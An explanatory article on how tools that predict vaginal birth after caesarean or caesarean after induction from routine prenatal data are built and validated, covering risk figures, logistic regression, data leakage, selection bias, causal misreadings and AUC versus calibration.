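# Validating tools that predict delivery outcomes from routine prenatal data before they are used in counselling

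## Birth choices, routine prenatal data and the calculators in use

A delivery prediction tool uses routine prenatal data, which midwives and doctors record at ordinary pregnancy visits, to estimate a woman's chance of a vaginal or caesarean birth as a percentage. Clinicians use this estimate in counselling, when a woman and her maternity team plan the birth. Validation tests whether the estimate is good enough for that use.

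These tools are mostly used for two decisions. A woman who has had a caesarean must choose between labour and another caesarean. Other women, often with no earlier caesarean, must decide whether to have labour induced, which means starting it with drugs or a mechanical device before it begins by itself.

### Labour or surgery after an earlier caesarean

Doctors call an attempt at vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean a trial of labour after caesarean (TOLAC). The alternative is a planned repeat caesarean, scheduled before labour. A trial ends either in a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) or in an unplanned caesarean, decided on after labour or induction has begun. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) guideline for British doctors, *Birth After Previous Caesarean Birth* (2015), puts the share of trials that end in VBAC at 72–75%, or 85–90% for women who have already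 given birth vaginally. *FIGO good practice recommendations for vaginal birth after cesarean section* (Barnea, Ramasauskaite and colleagues, 2025), written for the international federation of obstetric societies, lists rates in other countries from 57.6% in the Democratic Republic of Congo to 80.7% in Taiwan.

The complication that makes clinicians hesitate is uterine rupture. A caesarean leaves a scar in the wall of the uterus, and contractions can tear that scar open. The mother may bleed heavily and need a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus), and the baby may lose its oxygen supply. Barnea and colleagues take most of their absolute risks from a 2010 consensus conference of the US National Institutes of Health:

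| Outcome, per 100,000 women or births | TOLAC | Planned repeat caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Uterine rupture, at term | 778 | 22 |
| Death of the mother | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Hysterectomy | 157 | 280 |
| Blood transfusion | 900 | 1,200 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 130 | 50 |

Chance could explain the differences in hysterectomy and transfusion. In the other three rows, labour appears to carry a lower risk of death for the mother and surgery a lower risk for the baby, though all these deaths are rare.

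The estimated risk of uterine rupture varies considerably with which women are counted. RCOG tells women 1 in 200 (0.5%), while *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in women undergoing trial of labor after cesarean*, a study of one French hospital, cites recent estimates from 0.24% to 1.2%. *Uterine rupture risk during trial of labor after one cesarean* (Hansen, Mantel and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate in Sweden. It followed 11,947 women in Stockholm and Gotland whose only earlier birth was a caesarean, and 216 of them (1.8%) had a recorded rupture. Some of those records may describe partial tears. Counting only ruptures in which the baby was also short of oxygen left 52 cases (0.4%). A woman who has never given birth vaginally should probably hear a figure above 1 in 200, but how far above depends on whether partial tears are counted.

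The table shows a lower death rate with TOLAC, but Barnea and colleagues also report a Canadian study of about three million women in which severe illness or death of the mother was more common with TOLAC than with planned surgery (10.7 against 5.65 per 1,000 births). No randomised trials exist to settle the question, and a few women who booked surgery because they were already ill could shift a death rate this small.

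The averages for TOLAC also combine two very different births, vaginal birth and emergency caesarean. RCOG advises that VBAC has the fewest complications and a trial ending in emergency caesarean carries the greatest risk, with planned surgery somewhere between them. An unplanned operation comes after hours of labour, and the team may have little time to prepare. In England NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, asks hospitals to perform the most urgent caesareans within 30 minutes of the decision in most situations, whereas a planned one happens at a time that suits the woman or the hospital. Not all of the extra harm comes from the surgery, since surgeons often operate during labour because something has already gone wrong.

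A woman's overall risk from a trial of labour is therefore a weighted average. If p is her chance of VBAC, then

risk of TOLAC = p × (risk with VBAC) + (1 − p) × (risk with unplanned caesarean).

This is why the calculators estimate p. It is an imperfect stand-in for what she and her doctors fear, because two women with the same p may face different risks of uterine rupture. *Prediction of uterine rupture in singleton pregnancies with one prior cesarean birth*, an analysis of US births from 2014 to 2021, starts from the premise that nobody had produced a successful, validated model of rupture itself.

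Plans for more children also matter, because each caesarean raises the chance that the placenta will lie over the cervix (placenta praevia) in a later pregnancy. RCOG puts that chance at 1% after one caesarean, 1.7% after two and 2.8% after three or more. Among women with placenta praevia, the placenta also grows into the uterine wall in 11–14% of those with one earlier caesarean and 23–40% of those with two. A calculator that predicts only how the present birth will end omits these later risks. Some women also have little choice. Fewer than 16% of US counties offered labour after caesarean between 2016 and 2021, according to *Only 16% of U.S. counties offer labor after cesarean, study finds*, a notice from AONL, an association of nursing leaders.

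### Whether to induce labour

Induction is common. Hansen and colleagues put it at 30% of Swedish births, and Hamm, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Maternal Morbidity and Birth Satisfaction After Implementation of a Validated Calculator*, at more than 20% of American ones. The main worry is that induction will fail and end in an unplanned caesarean. Hamm and colleagues report that about a third of inductions do, but *Risk calculator to predict cesarean delivery among women* reports 19.2% across 4.18 million US inductions between 2012 and 2016. Differences in the mix of women probably explain much of the gap, so a caesarean rate after induction means little without a description of the women it covers.

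The risk of waiting depends on why the doctor proposed induction. Of the 1,610 women whom Hamm and colleagues followed in Philadelphia, 1,149 were induced for a medical reason, such as the mother's high blood pressure or the baby's poor growth, and another 150 because they had passed their due date. For these women, waiting prolongs exposure to whatever prompted the offer. The choice was more open for the remaining 311, whose inductions were elective or had other reasons.

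Some women will consider a third option, a planned caesarean without labour. Nearly one in six first-time mothers in the UK had one in 2023–24. *Outcomes of planned caesarean birth compared with planned or actual vaginal birth*, a 2026 update of NICE's evidence review, found more maternal infection and more blood clots in the veins after planned caesarean than after planned vaginal birth, but fewer admissions to neonatal units. Only three of its studies compared the two plans regardless of how the birth ended, which is the comparison a woman needs when choosing. The rest compared planned or actual caesareans with actual vaginal births, so their vaginal birth groups left out women who planned a vaginal birth but had a caesarean.

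After an earlier caesarean, the two decisions have to be made together, because induction raises the risk of uterine rupture, two- to three-fold according to RCOG. In the Swedish cohort, the uterus ruptured in 1.5% of labours that began spontaneously and 2.8% of induced ones. The risk seems to depend on the method of induction, since the rate was 4.2% with prostaglandins, drugs that soften the cervix, and 1.8% with a balloon catheter. CRICO's *Patients with Previous Cesarean Delivery*, a guideline from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, rules out prostaglandins for these women.

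### What routine prenatal data contain

At the first visit, a midwife or doctor records the woman's age, height and weight, and calculates her body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). They also record smoking, fertility treatment, long-standing illnesses such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and the number of earlier births and how each ended. Later visits add complications of the pregnancy, such as gestational diabetes and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), and the baby's estimated weight from ultrasound. *Mode of birth after caesarean section* describes a Scottish score for predicting vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) that also uses the number of years since the caesarean and the reason for it.

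These records lack some useful predictors. The Swedish database was missing under 5% of its values, but it held no details of the first caesarean, including the reason for it, which is one of the better predictors of whether the next labour will succeed. Clinicians often have to wait until a woman arrives for induction to examine her cervix and rate its readiness for labour with the Bishop score, which runs from 0 to 13. Specialised scans exist only for women whose doctors had a reason to order them.

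### How a logistic regression produces a percentage

Most of the calculators rest on logistic regression, a method that adds up a score from a woman's facts and converts the score into a probability. A recent model shows every step. Massalha, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-delivery prediction of vaginal delivery in late-onset foetal growth restriction*, studied 477 women at one Canadian centre whose babies were growing poorly late in pregnancy. None had had a caesarean before, all attempted labour, and 378 (79.2%) gave birth vaginally. The published equation is

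logit(P) = 4.810 − 1.525 × (first birth) − 0.073 × BMI − 0.763 × (abnormal Doppler ratio) − 1.293 × (pre-existing diabetes).

P is the probability of vaginal birth. Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. The Doppler ratio compares blood flow in the baby's brain with flow in the umbilical cord; a low value suggests that the baby is diverting blood to its brain because the placenta is failing. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The equation uses the logit instead of P because a sum of terms can take any value, including values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

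A woman expecting her first baby, with a BMI of 30, an abnormal ratio and no diabetes, would score 4.810 − 1.525 − 2.190 − 0.763 = 0.332. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives odds of 1.39 to 1, which is a probability of 1.39 / (1 + 1.39) = 0.58. The calculator would show her 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 65%.

The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Each coefficient acts on the odds, so the same fact can change two women's percentages by very different amounts. Diabetes would take this woman from 58% to 28%, and a woman with an earlier birth, a BMI of 25 and a normal ratio from 95% to about 85%. Both drops depend on a coefficient that Massalha and colleagues estimated from 18 women with diabetes, nine of whom gave birth vaginally. They warn that the coefficient may be unstable, which a patient cannot tell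 from the 28% on the screen.

The researchers measured how well the model separates the two outcomes using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who gave birth vaginally had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their model's AUC was 0.749 on the women used to build it, and 0.741 after a correction for testing it on those same women. Without the Doppler ratio the AUC would have been 0.731, so nearly all of the model's ability to separate the outcomes came from three facts in the ordinary record.

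### The two main calculators

The best-known tool is the VBAC calculator of the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a US group of research hospitals. *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007) describes how its developers fitted a logistic regression to 7,660 women at 19 academic centres. All had one earlier caesarean with a low horizontal cut in the uterus, and all attempted labour at term with a single baby lying head down. The six inputs were available at the first prenatal visit:

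- age
- BMI
- ethnicity
- any earlier vaginal birth
- any earlier VBAC
- whether the reason for the caesarean was one that might recur, such as a labour that stopped progressing

The AUC was about 0.75. In 2021 the network replaced the original calculator with a version that omits race and ethnicity, partly by adding high blood pressure (Kimani, 2024, *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*). The data did not change, and the calculator's web page, MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, still describes births from 1999 to 2002. The page also includes a warning against using the estimate as the only basis for a decision.

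The induction calculator came from the University of Pennsylvania in 2018. Its developers examined risk factors in nearly 500 induced women, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Hamm and colleagues list five inputs: height, BMI, whether the woman has given birth before, weeks of pregnancy at induction, and the cervical examination. Because the examination is required, a clinician can complete the calculation only when induction is about to start. The AUC was 0.73, including in a database of more than 200,000 deliveries at 19 hospitals. The tool is for women at 37 weeks or later with a single head-down baby, unbroken waters and a cervix not yet ready for labour. It excludes anyone with an earlier caesarean, so no woman should receive a result from both calculators.

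The calculator is in daily use. The Pennsylvania hospital made it standard care in July 2018, and *Ehr‐Integration of an Evidence‐Based Calculator for Cesarean Risk During Induction* (Hamm, Steele and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was added to the electronic health record at two units in April 2023. Its use of height may surprise an English clinician, because NICE advises against using a woman's height to decide how she should give birth, as height does not accurately predict whether the baby will fit through her pelvis. The calculator uses height differently, as one of five inputs, but the clinician could fairly ask to see the evidence for including it.

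Newer machine-learning models replace the fixed sum with functions that can fit curved relationships and combinations of predictors that nobody specified in advance. Massalha and colleagues cite one project in women with a BMI of 40 or more that reported AUCs of about 0.80 for logistic regression and machine-learning models using data available at admission.

### Six claims to test separately

NICE asks clinicians to tell women that its own tables of benefits and risks are summaries, and that "precise numerical risk estimates cannot be given for individual women". A calculator appears to offer such an estimate. Whether a clinician should share it depends on several claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. *Validation of the prediction model for success of vaginal birth* gives an early example. In women other than those used to build it, the 2007 VBAC calculator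 had an AUC of 0.70, close to the original, so it still ranked women fairly well by their chance of VBAC. But where it predicted a chance above 50%, actual VBAC rates were consistently 10–20% lower than predicted, so its estimates were too high for many women.

For the woman with the 58% estimate, the claims are these:

1. The tool ranks women correctly. She is more likely to give birth vaginally than a woman with an estimate of 28%. This is discrimination.
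2. Its numbers are right. Of 100 women who receive an estimate of 58%, about 58 give birth vaginally. This is calibration.
3. The numbers are right here, at her hospital and in this year, where doctors may be quicker or slower to operate than those at the hospital that supplied the data. Testing this takes external validation, a trial of the finished model on people from elsewhere.
4. They are right for her group. A tool can be accurate on average and still be too low for women with diabetes, say, and too high for everyone else.
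5. They improve decisions. With the number in front of her, she is more likely to choose the birth that suits her own priorities than she would have been without it.
6. They improve outcomes. Women and babies whose clinicians use the tool fare better than similar women and babies whose clinicians do not.

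## What the predicted probability refers to

An estimate of 58% is a share of some group of women, and it is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which group. A full definition names the outcome, the information used in the prediction, when a clinician has that information, the choice the women had made, and the care they received. The MFMU Network page gives most of this for the VBAC calculator. The calculator uses what a clinician can record at a first prenatal visit to estimate the probability of vaginal birth among women with one earlier caesarean who reached 37 weeks with a single live baby and attempted labour under the care of the network's hospitals between 1999 and 2002.

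Many developers are less explicit about which risk their tool predicts, and this matters most where treatment affects the outcome. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction meets causal inference* that a patient's "risk" could mean the risk with no treatment, the risk under usual treatment, or the risk of something happening before treatment starts. Their example is QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Some people in its data began taking statins during those ten years, so its percentages are lower than the risk without statins. A doctor who reads them as the risk without statins will prescribe statins to too few patients.

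Calculators for birth after caesarean have a similar ambiguity. They estimate

P(VBAC | her recorded facts, among women who attempted labour),

while a woman who is still deciding needs

P(VBAC if she were to attempt labour | her recorded facts).

The two are equal only under conditions that a developer has to argue for.

### A model built from birth certificates

One recent model is a hard case for nearly every part of the definition. Anand (2025), in *Predicting VBAC Outcomes from U.S. Natality Data*, began with 25,994,734 US birth records from 2017 to 2023 and kept single births to women with one or two earlier caesareans who had attempted labour. That left 738,242 records. Dropping every record with a missing value left 643,029, of which 473,016 (73.6%) ended in VBAC. (A table comparing the two outcomes counts 727,430 women, so it probably describes an earlier stage of the filtering.)

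The 47 candidate predictors covered the mother's background, insurance, illnesses, earlier births and prenatal care. Anand fitted three kinds of model and tested each on records held back from the fitting:

| Model | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum of the predictors | 0.709 |
| XGBoost | Up to 600 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it | 0.727 |
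| Neural network | Three layers of simple units that combine the predictors in curved and joint ways | 0.7287 |

The newer methods raised the AUC by about 0.02. Anand suggests that the models are close to the limit of what can be predicted from birth certificates, which seems right because such different methods performed similarly. The MFMU calculator reached an AUC of about 0.75 with a handful of facts, including the reason for the first caesarean, which the certificates don't record. However, AUCs from different groups of women are not strictly comparable.

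Anand offers the work as a foundation for a counselling tool and leaves for future work both validation in hospital records and trials of the interface with obstetricians. The difficulties below concern what the predicted probability would mean if a clinic used the model as it stands.

### Women who attempted labour and women still deciding

Developers of VBAC models have to leave out women who had a planned repeat caesarean, because nobody knows how labour would have ended for them. In the United States, this excludes most women who have had a caesarean. The CDC, which publishes the country's birth data, calculates the national VBAC rate by dividing VBACs by all births to women with an earlier caesarean. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* (Foley, Blee and colleagues) gives a rate of 14% for 2023, which must have been calculated this way. Among the women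 in Anand's study, who all attempted labour, the rate was 73.6%. If that rate applied nationally, about 19% of women with an earlier caesarean attempted labour (0.14 / 0.736), so a US model would describe roughly one in five of these women.

Let s be the share who attempted labour. The chance of VBAC if everyone had tried is

s × (chance among those who tried) + (1 − s) × (chance among the rest, had they tried).

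The last quantity is unknown. With s at 0.19, the total could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others would have given birth vaginally, to 95%, if all of them would have. More records of attempted labours would not narrow this range. Both extremes are implausible, but if 60% of the others would have given birth vaginally, the total would be 63%, about ten points below the rate among women who tried.

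Applying the prediction to women who did not attempt labour requires assuming that they had the same chance of a vaginal birth as women with the same recorded facts who did. Whether that is believable depends on why they had surgery. A woman whose hospital does not offer labour after caesarean, or who wanted a fixed date, may have had as good a chance as anyone. If her doctor advised surgery because the baby looked large and the first labour had gone badly, her chance was probably lower, and a model without those facts will overestimate it for women like her. The MFMU calculator partly accounts for this by including the reason for the first caesarean. Anand's model is more prone to this error because the birth certificate records the number of earlier caesareans but not the reasons for them. The choice is also not always the woman's. Foley and colleagues cite research in which women from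 minority groups were less likely to be offered a trial of labour.

A calculator needs to be accurate for women who could reasonably have either labour or surgery, but not for the women who had surgery and were never candidates for labour. Unrecorded details are most likely to have determined the decision when both options were reasonable.

Other branches of medicine have the same problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of models that predict outcomes on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

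This matters less where more women attempt labour after a caesarean, and that share varies widely. *Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model*, a study of teaching hospitals in Addis Ababa, found that 282 of 497 women with one earlier caesarean (56.7%) attempted labour, and cites a range of 37% to 97% across studies in sub-Saharan Africa. Where 97% attempt labour, data on those who did so cover nearly all the women who would be counselled.

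It is also easy to mix up the two groups when checking a model. *Validation of a predictive model for successful vaginal birth after cesarean section* found rates of vaginal birth far below the predictions, and attributes this to only 42% of women attempting labour. The low attempt rate would explain the gap most directly if the observed rates include women who went straight to surgery. The study would then be comparing a prediction for women who attempt labour with a result for a group that includes women who did not, and the gap would not show that the model was wrong about women in labour.

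Birth certificate data can also count planned caesareans as successes, but not as failures. Hospitals answer the question about a trial of labour only when the birth was a caesarean, and CDC's *Guide to Completing the Facility Worksheet for the Certificate of Live Birth* defines a trial as labour "with plans for a vaginal delivery". Suppose two women are booked for caesareans and both go into labour early. One reaches the operating theatre in time, and her record should show no trial, so Anand's filter removes her. The other gives birth vaginally before the surgeon is ready and counts as a VBAC. There are probably few such births, but they cannot be counted from the certificates.

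### What the clinician knows on the day

A model for a first visit should use only what a clinician knows at that visit. Two of the inputs that Anand describes as "routinely collected, early-pregnancy variables", weight gain and gestational age, are final only at delivery. The CDC calculates weight gain by subtracting the mother's weight before pregnancy from her weight at delivery, and gestational age is the clinician's estimate at delivery. The model therefore uses information from after the moment of prediction, which statisticians call leakage. A midwife seeing a woman at ten weeks would have to guess both values, and nobody has measured how well the model performs on guesses.

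Place of delivery, which Anand's methods list among the inputs to the logistic regression, may be a worse case. The CDC's categories include home births and freestanding birth centres, which have no operating theatre on site, so practically every birth recorded there is vaginal. If a woman plans a home birth, transfers during labour and has a caesarean, her certificate shows a hospital birth. The recorded place therefore depends partly on how the labour went. A woman who told the clinic that she was planning a home birth would receive a figure based only on women who gave birth at home, excluding those who had planned to but transferred to hospital.

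The size of the distortion is hard to guess. Average gestational age was almost identical in the two groups (38.58 weeks for VBAC, 38.61 for repeat caesarean), so it may contribute little by itself. Refitting the models without the late information would be an easy way to measure the distortion.

Yang (2026) raises the same issue as Anand. *Predicting Cesarean Section Delivery in the United States Using Machine Learning* modelled 38 million births with features "observable prior to delivery", including total weight gain and the number of prenatal visits. Both are available the day before the birth, but not to a woman choosing a hospital at 12 weeks.

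The timing of the data can affect AUC more than the choice of algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting the Mode of Delivery*, a systematic review, reports a Jerusalem study of 9,888 births after one caesarean, in which the AUC was 0.745 with first-trimester data and 0.793 with data available just before labour. This 0.048 difference is more than twice the gap between Anand's neural network and logistic regression. Ranking two models by AUC is therefore fair only if both make their predictions at the same point in pregnancy.

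The remedy is a separate model for each consultation. For the 2021 version of the VBAC calculator, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, considered only facts that a clinician could establish at an initial prenatal visit. Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Using Information at Admission for Delivery*, published a second model that adds facts known at the end of pregnancy. Weight gain is a valid predictor at that stage because it can be measured by then. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an improved prediction model for vaginal birth*, use the ratio of weight gain to pre-pregnancy weight in a Chinese model for the onset of labour.

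Anand is wrong that the original VBAC calculator needs information available only at term, but the criticism has some merit. Grobman and colleagues built the 2021 version from 11,687 women who had all reached 37 weeks with a live, head-down baby. A woman at her first visit cannot know that she will do the same, so she should be told that the estimate assumes she will. Anand's newer model included preterm births, so in this respect it suits an early consultation better.

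### A caesarean is partly a decision

Unlike a uterine rupture, a caesarean during labour depends on a clinician recommending it and the woman agreeing, and clinicians differ over how long to wait. Imagine two hospitals with identical patients, where 30 in every 100 labours slow enough to cause concern. Doctors operate on 20 of those 30 women at the first hospital and 28 at the second. If all the other women deliver vaginally, the rates of vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) are 80% and 72%. The probabilities from a model fitted to either hospital's records will therefore partly reflect when its doctors choose to operate, even though they appear to describe only the women.

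In the framework of van Geloven and colleagues, the predicted probability most closely matches the risk of an outcome that includes treatment. Such a prediction applies to new patients only if their doctors treat similar people at rates similar to those of the doctors in the original data. If the new doctors perform caesareans more readily, the predicted chance of caesarean will be too low, even if the patients' biology is the same.

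Rates of VBAC among women who attempt labour vary widely, even within one country. The Addis Ababa study found a rate of 69.4% and cites another Ethiopian study that found 44.5%. For Nigeria, it cites rates of 73% and 45.1%. Medical practice is unlikely to explain all of this variation, since the studies may also have differed in which women were allowed to labour.

Yang's data provide more direct but ambiguous evidence. Models predicted caesarean much better among high-risk women (AUC 0.84 to 0.86) than among low-risk women (0.72 to 0.74). Yang attributes this difference to doctors' discretion and local custom, which may well play a larger part when there is no clear medical reason to operate. But the AUC would have been lower in the low-risk group anyway, because Yang defined that group partly by excluding women with an earlier caesarean, which multiplied the odds of another by about 45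 in the full sample. The remaining women were more alike, and so harder to rank by risk.

The insurance figures are harder to explain biologically. In Yang's full sample, women who paid for their own care had about 38% lower odds of a caesarean, after adjustment for their recorded health and county. Anand also found that VBAC was somewhat more likely among self-paying women and less likely among those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. How a woman pays could affect where she gives birth and who looks after her, and self-paying women may also include more who planned to avoid hospital. A calculator that uses insurance as an input builds any such differences into its predictions for later patients.

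### Why a "what-if" slider needs causal evidence

Anand proposes a web tool in which clinicians could explore "what-if" scenarios, such as a change in a woman's BMI or illnesses. Such a tool is attractive and easy to build. For example, the equation published by Massalha and colleagues gives a first-time mother with a BMI of 30 and an abnormal Doppler ratio a 58% predicted chance of vaginal birth. Entering a BMI of 25 instead adds 5 × 0.073 = 0.365 to her score and raises the predicted chance to 67%.

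The 67% is an estimate for other women, whose BMI was already 25. They may differ from her in diet, income, the size of their babies and how readily their doctors perform caesareans. Reading the nine-point difference as the benefit of losing weight assumes that none of these differences affects the outcome, and a model built for prediction gives no grounds for that assumption. In symbols, P(vaginal birth | BMI is 25) is not the same as P(vaginal birth | someone changes her BMI to 25).

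Reading the difference between two predictions as the effect of a treatment can get the direction of that effect wrong. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues use a New Zealand model of heart disease to predict the five-year risk for a woman who smokes and takes tablets for high blood pressure. Her predicted risk is 11%, but it drops to 8% if the entry is changed to "no tablets". People who take the tablets have usually had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model does not include, so the drop does not mean that stopping the tablets would lower her risk.

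Adding predictors to a model can make its coefficients a worse guide to each predictor's total effect. During the covid-19 pandemic, a model of deaths among more than 17 million British adults gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, and policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of their protection measures as a result. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, and comparing smokers with non-smokers who have equally healthy lungs leaves out much of the harm of smoking. Similarly, if a high BMI has some of its effect through diabetes, a model that includes both will understate the total effect of BMI. Other differences between heavier and lighter women may push the coefficient the other way, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which error is larger.

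A simpler objection applies to Anand's inputs. The BMI input is pre-pregnancy BMI, which a woman can no longer change when she sees the slider. She can still change her weight gain, and women who gained more had fewer VBACs, but gain also depends on how long the pregnancy lasts and on fluid retention, which can be a sign of pre-eclampsia. Gestational age might be the most misleading slider. VBAC was more likely at higher gestational ages in the logistic regression, and a woman considering induction at 39 weeks could take that as a reason to wait.

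To support a slider, a developer would need a randomised trial of the change in question, or observational data detailed enough to adjust for the reasons women differ. More computing power does not help, as van Geloven and colleagues stress, because a neural network fitted to the same records lacks the same information.

### The chance of vaginal birth and the chance of injury

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of VBAC leaves out much of what a woman may want to know, such as her risk of uterine rupture. On US birth certificates, "vaginal birth" includes births with forceps or a vacuum cup, which a woman whose main fear is a tear into the anal sphincter would not consider the same result as an unassisted birth. The certificates have boxes for such tears, for a ruptured uterus and for unplanned hysterectomy, but Anand modelled only the route of birth.

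In *A Novel and Modern Calculator to Predict Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery*, Dunn and Levine argue that existing tools give no individual estimate of harm to mother or baby. Their 2025 calculator, developed with colleagues, is a decision tree built from data on 8,078 women in the registry behind the MFMU calculator. It predicts VBAC with an AUC of 0.72 and also estimates the risk of uterine rupture and of two groups of complications, one for the mother and one for the baby.

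This is closer to what women ask, but the data for it are limited. At the rupture rates in the RCOG and FIGO guidance (0.5% and 0.78%), 8,078 labours would contain only about 40 to 63 ruptures, and a decision tree has to divide those among its branches. The grouped outcomes combine events of very different severity. A readmission to hospital counts the same as a hysterectomy in the mother's group, and the baby's group ranges from a low pH in the cord blood to death, so a woman told that her risk of complications is 10% would not know which kind to expect.

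Predictions of injury also depend on the care given to the women whose data were used to build the model, and this can make them dangerous to rely on. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model built to identify pneumonia patients who could safely go home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them intensively, and sending them home would have taken that treatment away. An obstetric model could fail in the same way. If senior staff watch certain high-risk labours closely and operate at the first sign of trouble, few of those women will have injuries on record. A calculator based on those records could then underestimate the risk for similar women in a unit that has no senior doctor at night.

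## Discrimination and calibration

Of two models that predict the same outcome at the same visit, one may rank women better (discrimination) while the other gives more accurate percentages (calibration). Developers of delivery models nearly always report discrimination but report calibration much less often, even though a woman in a consultation is told a percentage rather than her rank.

### What an AUC of 0.73 means

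The AUC is the average score across every possible pair of one woman who had the outcome and one who did not. A pair scores 1 if the woman with the outcome had the higher prediction, 0 if she had the lower one and ½ if the two were equal. Suppose a tool predicted a chance of VBAC of 80%, 70% and 55% for three women who had one, and 60% and 40% for two women whose labours ended in an unplanned caesarean. Five of the six pairs score 1 and the other (55% against 60%) scores 0, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

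The induction calculator predicts caesarean with an AUC of 0.73. If we randomly drew 100 pairs from its data, each with one woman who had a caesarean and one who did not, the woman who had the caesarean would have the higher predicted risk in about 73 pairs. This does not mean that 73% of women receive a correct prediction, and the AUC does not show whether a predicted risk of 30% should have been 20% or 40%. The AUC also measures a task that clinicians never face, which is to pick which of two women will have a caesarean when one of them is certain to.

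An AUC well below 1 can be the best that anyone could achieve. Imagine 200 women attempting labour after a caesarean. Half have a true chance of VBAC of 60%, half have a true chance of 88%, and a model assigns every one of them exactly the right figure. They would have about 148 VBACs and 52 unplanned caesareans, which is close to the 73.6% success rate in Anand's data. This gives 148 × 52 = 7,696 pairs:

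- In 88 × 40 = 3,520 pairs, the woman with the VBAC had the higher prediction.
- In 60 × 12 = 720 pairs, she had the lower one.
- In the remaining 3,456 pairs, both women had the same prediction.

The AUC is (3,520 + 3,456/2) / 7,696 = 0.68. Even a flawless model would have a mediocre AUC here, because the outcome still depends mostly on chance when the model makes its prediction. Only new information that better separates the two groups could raise the AUC.

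The AUC also depends on how much the women differ from one another. *Enhancing Obstetric Decision-Making With AI* (Abdelgadir Elhabeeb, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 studies of machine-learning models for mode of delivery. The lowest AUCs in the review, 0.61 to 0.69, come from 3,116 Swedish women attempting labour after a caesarean in their only previous birth. None of them had given birth vaginally, so the models could not use previous vaginal birth, one of the best predictors. A model with the same AUC in a more varied group of women would be worse.

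### Why models that use labour data score higher

The credible AUCs above 0.90 for mode of delivery come from models that use data from labour itself. In *Dynamic machine learning models for predicting cesarean delivery risk*, Givon, Bor and colleagues (2025) studied 262,632 women who had gone into labour and had no earlier caesarean. They reached an AUC of 0.92 by adding the progress of labour and patterns in the baby's heart rate to the usual predictors, such as age and BMI. Their model was a logistic regression, which the older calculators also use, so a more sophisticated algorithm cannot explain the higher AUC.

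In *Explainable machine learning model for predicting cesarean section following induction of labor*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried seven algorithms on data from 180,700 induced women with no previous caesarean in two Australian states. They used only facts known before the induction began, because they wanted a tool for women who were still deciding whether to be induced. Their chosen model had an AUC of 0.76 on later births and 0.75 on births in a third state.

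Delivery outcomes are easier to predict during labour than before it. At 36 weeks nobody knows how strong the contractions will be, how the baby's head will turn or how its heart will respond, but twelve hours into labour a midwife knows a good deal about all of this. A woman whose cervix has opened to 9 cm in five hours will very probably give birth vaginally, while one who has been at 5 cm since the morning may well not. In an Israeli study of 94,480 labours, which Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues include, AUCs ranged from 0.817 to 0.932 depending on the model and how far labour had gone. A model run at the start of a caesarean would have an AUC of almost exactly 1, because the type of delivery would already be clear.

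Some of the gain probably comes from the decision to operate as well as from the biology. Doctors recommend a caesarean because of slow dilation or a worrying heart rate, so a model that includes these signs is partly detecting a decision already under way.

A model that needs data from labour cannot help a woman at an antenatal visit, because those data do not exist yet. Entering typical values would only give her the prediction for a typical labour. By the time the real values are available, she can no longer choose a caesarean before labour. The model might help a doctor decide whether to wait another two hours, but a developer would have to test it for that purpose.

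Some models use predictors that would not be available when a clinician is meant to use the model. Hunt, Bonnett and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review of Clinical Prediction Models*, examined 63 studies of models for emergency caesarean and found this problem in 23. Four of these used the baby's birth weight to make a prediction before the birth. A Danish project in the review by Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues has an "antenatal" model whose listed inputs include an epidural, which a woman normally has in labour. A clinic using that model before labour could therefore not expect quite the same AUCs as those reported, which were 0.73 to 0.75 depending on the method.

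Even a sound model can predict too late for counselling. Hunt and colleagues judged only eight of the models sound enough to consider for clinical use, subject to more testing. Six predict the outcome just before induction, and only one, designed for use at 36 weeks, leaves time to arrange a planned caesarean.

### What the systematic reviews found

In 2022 Black, Henderson and colleagues published the standard survey of VBAC models, which covered 57 studies containing 38 different models, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.95. They judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design or analysis could easily have distorted the results. Anand, who cites the review as the reason for building a larger model, adds that most of the data sets were small and came from single institutions. Models for use close to delivery generally did better than models for early pregnancy,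 so much of the variation in AUC probably reflects timing and sample size.

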